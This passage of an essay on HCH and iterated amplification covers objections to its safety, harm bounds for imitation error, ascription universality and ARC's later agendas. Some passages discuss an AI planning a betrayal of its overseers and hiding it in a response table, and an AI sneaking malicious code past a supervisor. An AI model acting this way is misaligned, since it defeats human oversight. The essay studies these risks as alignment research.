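Hubinger evaluates competitiveness separately from alignment. He thought imitative amplification might be competitive because it benefits from general progress in language modelling, and because language may be enough for the most important work, such as helping to design the next AI. He also thought developers could probably use a method that needs a constant factor more resources, even in a race. These are reasons to expect HCH to be useful, but they do not show that the useful version would also be safe.

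### Good people in a bad organisation

The third step assumes that a tree of well-meaning people is itself well-meaning. Hubinger says there is a strong case for this if the people have instructions not to do things like run arbitrary programs by hand. A commenter replied that human society is also a group of humans, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would choose.

To show how this might happen, Yudkowsky imagines copies of a person who knows only arithmetic, is clever enough to learn algebra in a day, and disappears at the end of that day. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks that requires calculus. If they manage it by following steps that none of them understands, their good intentions cannot influence the result, because none of them can tell whether the tree is using the method for good or ill.

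Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned process, but said that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, which he hoped to keep out of every round of amplification. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

A second danger is an input that, like the "universal answer", spreads through the tree by corrupting its readers. It could be a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. One proposed defence, the "low-bandwidth overseer", lets each person see only a small amount of information at a time. Wei Dai objected that people restricted this way may be able to do complex tasks only by mechanically running a program, which Hubinger's instructions forbid. Hubinger replied that this would make HCH less capable rather than less aligned, and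 that he thought overseers needed to see large amounts of information anyway. Seeing that much exposes them to the inputs the restriction was meant to keep out.

Ideas could also spread through a very large tree because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true. Christiano took this seriously enough to propose having HCH check its own work. A filter looks for the best argument that a piece of HCH's reasoning is harmful, then asks whether the argument is convincing. It runs the check three times and takes a majority. Suppose that HCH goes wrong with probability ε on any question, and that the extra work makes each check k times as likely to go wrong. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a majority fails is at most

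3(kε)².

If ε is one in a million and k is 100, this is about 3 in 100 million. But an input that corrupts one checker would probably corrupt all three.

In a later discussion, a defender of HCH suggested that it could spend more than 99% of its time on such precautions, with parallel teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. In training, this would increase the human work only by a constant factor.

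More checking does not help with mistakes that everyone in the tree shares. In 2023 Wei Dai was still looking for positive arguments that HCH is good, and asked why it should be a good target when human reasoning is so unreliable. People are overconfident on almost every topic, including ethics, and a billion copies of an overconfident person may criticise one another at length and all remain overconfident.

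The third step is therefore a plausible assumption without much direct evidence. Experiments with small trees of real people could test whether such trees resist misleading inputs and notice bad plans, but they would provide less evidence about a tree with a billion nodes.

### What closeness carries over

Even if all of these objections fail and HCH is completely safe, a model close to HCH might still be dangerous, because a single rare answer can do more harm than many common ones.

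Let K be the greatest harm that one answer can do. Let δ be the total variation distance between the model's answers and HCH's, which means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of answers. Then

average harm from the model ≤ average harm from HCH + δK.

If the worst answer could cost $1 billion, and developers will accept at most $10 of extra harm per question on average, the bound requires δ to be no more than 1 in 100 million. To confirm that rate by sampling with 95% confidence, they would need to compare about 300 million answers with HCH's and find no departures, but they can rarely obtain HCH's answers.

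Two models show why the rate of agreement is a poor guide:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that depart from HCH's | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of each departure | $100 | $1 billion |
| Average cost per question | $1 | $1,000 |

Model B agrees with HCH far more often than model A, but does a thousand times as much harm. Model A might sometimes leave a paragraph out of a security report, while model B occasionally recommends an update that gives an attacker control of the network.

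The two recommendations may also look almost identical. Changing one character in a web address can turn a safe download into a malicious one. Yudkowsky expected that if an imitation is close to the human only in the ordinary geometric distance between their outputs, a clever adversary would destroy its safety guarantee very quickly.

Developers can reduce K as well as δ. If a model only drafts reports that an expert checks before anyone acts on them, the worst answer might cost $10,000 instead of $1 billion. A δ of 0.1% is then low enough to meet the $10 limit. This works only if the model cannot persuade the expert to accept a harmful report or cause harm through another channel.

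### The claims that remain

Instead of saying that a model is safe because it approximates HCH, a developer can make several narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The loss leads to HCH on these questions. | A proof that the questions have finite depth, or some other proof of convergence, and a fixed policy for the human |
| HCH, for this person with these instructions, tries to do what we want on these tasks. | Trials with real people, including attempts to mislead them, and a reason to expect larger trees to behave in the same way |
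| The model usually gives HCH's answer to questions like these. | The copying error at each depth, the effect of wrong subanswers, and the coverage of subquestions |
| The model's departures from HCH do little harm on average. | The evidence for the previous claim, and a limit on the harm that any one answer can do |
| The model never works against its overseers, whatever the question. | A successful search for harmful inputs, or an understanding of how the model works internally |

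The third claim can be useful even if nobody has established the second. A company might want a model that reproduces its analysts' combined judgement on routine questions, and could check this by comparing samples of the model's work with careful work by people. The final claim is the worst-case guarantee that Christiano wanted, and closeness to HCH is hardly any evidence for it. A model could also meet that guarantee while answering quite differently from HCH.

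### Thinking that HCH would approve of

Christiano also considered goals other than copying HCH. According to Wei Dai, by 2019 Christiano and others working on the method usually planned to distil by reinforcement learning. A model trained this way need not give the same answers as HCH, so something else has to connect it to HCH.

One account of Christiano's agenda suggested that the model should think in ways that HCH would approve of. For example, a fast model might recognise a faulty router from a pattern that no analyst has described. Its reasoning would not resemble a tree of people dividing up questions, but HCH might still approve of it if HCH could examine the pattern and see why it works. The account's author admitted to being confused about what this approval meant and what it implied about the model's abilities.

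Closeness then has to measure whether HCH would accept how the model reached its answers. The answers themselves can differ from HCH's, sometimes because they are better. But HCH can judge the model's reasoning only if it can understand it. Otherwise, the model could have information about a danger that its overseer overlooks.

### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define an overseer that misses nothing of this kind. He called this property ascription universality and believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has it. The definition compares the beliefs of a question-answering system A, such as HCH, with those of another computation C.

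We find A's beliefs by asking it questions and taking its answers at face value. C may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For instance, we might infer from a chess program's moves that it "believes" black will win a certain line. But the method of ascription must not add knowledge that the program lacks. If a program answers yes to everything, we shouldn't credit it with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

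The comparison is made from the point of view of an observer. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼<sub>A</sub> for A's and 𝔼<sub>C</sub> for C's. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼<sub>A</sub>, 𝔼<sub>C</sub>)] = 𝔼[𝔼<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ(𝔼<sub>A</sub>, 𝔼<sub>C</sub>)].

In other words, the observer always uses A's estimate, even after hearing C's. Suppose HCH estimates a 10% chance that an attacker can get into a network, and a trained model estimates 70%. If HCH's estimate already reflects all the information behind the model's, the observer should stay at 10%. If the observer moves to 40%, the model's estimate seems to reflect information that HCH's does not, so HCH does not dominate the model.

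No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore asks for a family of systems A[C], one for each computation C, that grow with the complexity of C. He hoped that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

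Such an overseer would be valuable in training. Suppose it rewards each action with its own estimate of how good that action is, and the model chooses action 1 over action 2 because the reward is higher. Then the overseer must think action 1 is better, and the observer, who trusts the overseer over the model, expects so too. For example, a model could not fool this overseer by copying a story from an obscure book, because the overseer would know whatever the model knows about the book. The argument covers only actions that the overseer evaluates during training, not what the model does later in a new situation.

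Christiano's examples suggest when HCH might succeed. If C works by deduction from rules that fit past data, HCH can check that the rules fit the data, adopt them and follow the same deductions. HCH has a harder task if C simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation may contain a lot of information about Alice and Bob, but HCH has to work out which atoms they are made of before it can use that information.

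The definition has several difficulties:

- It depends on the observer. A debate judged by Christiano might be universal from his point of view, but a debate judged by Alice is universal for him only if he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.
- Protecting people from complicated inputs also cuts them off from knowledge that they can use only when they see a lot of information at once. This can destroy universality, although Christiano thought that people with unrestricted inputs would probably behave badly.
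- It concerns what the observer expects, so an overseer could meet the definition and still turn out to be wrong.

Christiano distinguished perfectly optimised systems from practical ones and did not think any of the practical versions he listed would be universal without further ideas.

*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) identifies another gap. An AI might search for a good moment to betray its overseers, and training might then compress the results into a simple table of responses. We would not normally ascribe beliefs to a table, so an overseer might dominate the final model and still miss the plan. The overseer therefore has to dominate the whole training process. Hubinger also considered a related test, in which a system's stated beliefs must be as informative as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. Christiano thought this was probably a better approach in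 the long run, and expected the right definition to work both for overseeing other models and for making HCH itself secure.

If the safety claim rests on universality, the trained model no longer has to be close to HCH, but HCH's knowledge has to cover everything the model has learned. Low imitation error is not evidence that HCH's knowledge is this broad.

### Deliberation and trial and error

Abram Demski compared HCH with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. A logical inductor works like a market in which many simple strategies bet on which statements will turn out to be true. Strategies that bet well gain influence over the prices, which serve as the inductor's beliefs. The aim is for no efficient strategy to make unlimited profits from the market's mistakes.

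HCH amplifies one person at one moment. The people in the tree can think about a question at great length, but their initial strategy for answering questions never improves. Demski described HCH as a freeze-frame of the logical induction process, with the enormous tree counting as a single moment of thought.

A logical inductor provably trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, which gives it a formal reason to endorse the way its beliefs will change. HCH has no comparable theorem. At the fixed point, further consultation doesn't change HCH's answers, but they may still be unwise. Demski suggested that suitable assumptions about the human might one day give HCH a similar guarantee.

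Christiano replied that there are two main ways to make better predictions. Trial and error, as in logical induction, works eventually. But it doesn't optimise what people want, and strategies with goals of their own may gain influence by predicting well. They could then do harm a limited number of times before the market stopped giving them weight. Deliberation, as in HCH, takes its goals from the person who starts it, and a strong enough person may be able to keep such strategies out, but nobody knows whether deliberation works.

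Demski doubted that the line is so sharp. People who deliberate also compare hypotheses and give more weight to those that predict well, which is a form of trial and error. If HCH does this on a large scale, it may face the same hostile strategies. If it avoids this, it may be unable to learn what a trained model has learned from data, and then it would not be universal.

### Goals in use since 2021

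More recent plans state their goals in other terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, based its early agenda on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. An older page from ARC says the group was unsatisfied with any algorithm if it could think of a plausible way the algorithm might eventually fail. Like universality, this work focused on what a model knows, but it did not require HCH to be the overseer.

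*Introducing Superalignment* announced OpenAI's 2023 programme to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, Christiano said that the approach of Jan Leike, one of the programme's leaders, "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH" but on whether teams of weaker AIs can keep a stronger one in check. Leike framed the question as whether a smart AI could sneak malicious code past a motivated supervisor who has help from a similarly smart AI. Developers can investigate this on real systems without deciding what an ideal tree of humans would say.

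Leike thought there had never been good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. Christiano also thought amplification and debate were unlikely to do so without major conceptual progress. But he still regarded breaking tasks into parts as a core ingredient of the laboratories' default approach, even without the argument for indefinite scaling that first justified it.

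A more recent statement of ARC's agenda, which one of its researchers wrote as a personal view, describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to make that estimate small. The plan also requires "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs. The statement does not mention HCH, but the function can be slow and impractical, so HCH could in principle serve as this function if someone asked it for the scores.

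The researcher instead describes a mixture of corrigibility and indirect normativity. Corrigibility means roughly that the AI defers to its user and lets people correct it. Indirect normativity means that the AI follows its best guess about what an idealised future version of the user would want. In the modest version that the researcher finds most plausible, the AI keeps the user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the person they later become. The AI must also improve the world by that person's standards without manipulating them into approving. ARC had spent very little time on this part recently, and the researcher called it the most neglected part of the agenda.

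Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and his account of its plan does not mention HCH either. ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss function from those predictions. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. If ARC succeeded, its work could provide evidence about how a model behaves on questions unlike those in training, which a low imitation loss does not establish.

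There is no sign that a major AI company stated its goal in terms of HCH in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic states its goal in Claude's constitution. Hubinger, who now works there, did use an idealised standard in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew more and thought longer, and considered the choice between them a close call.
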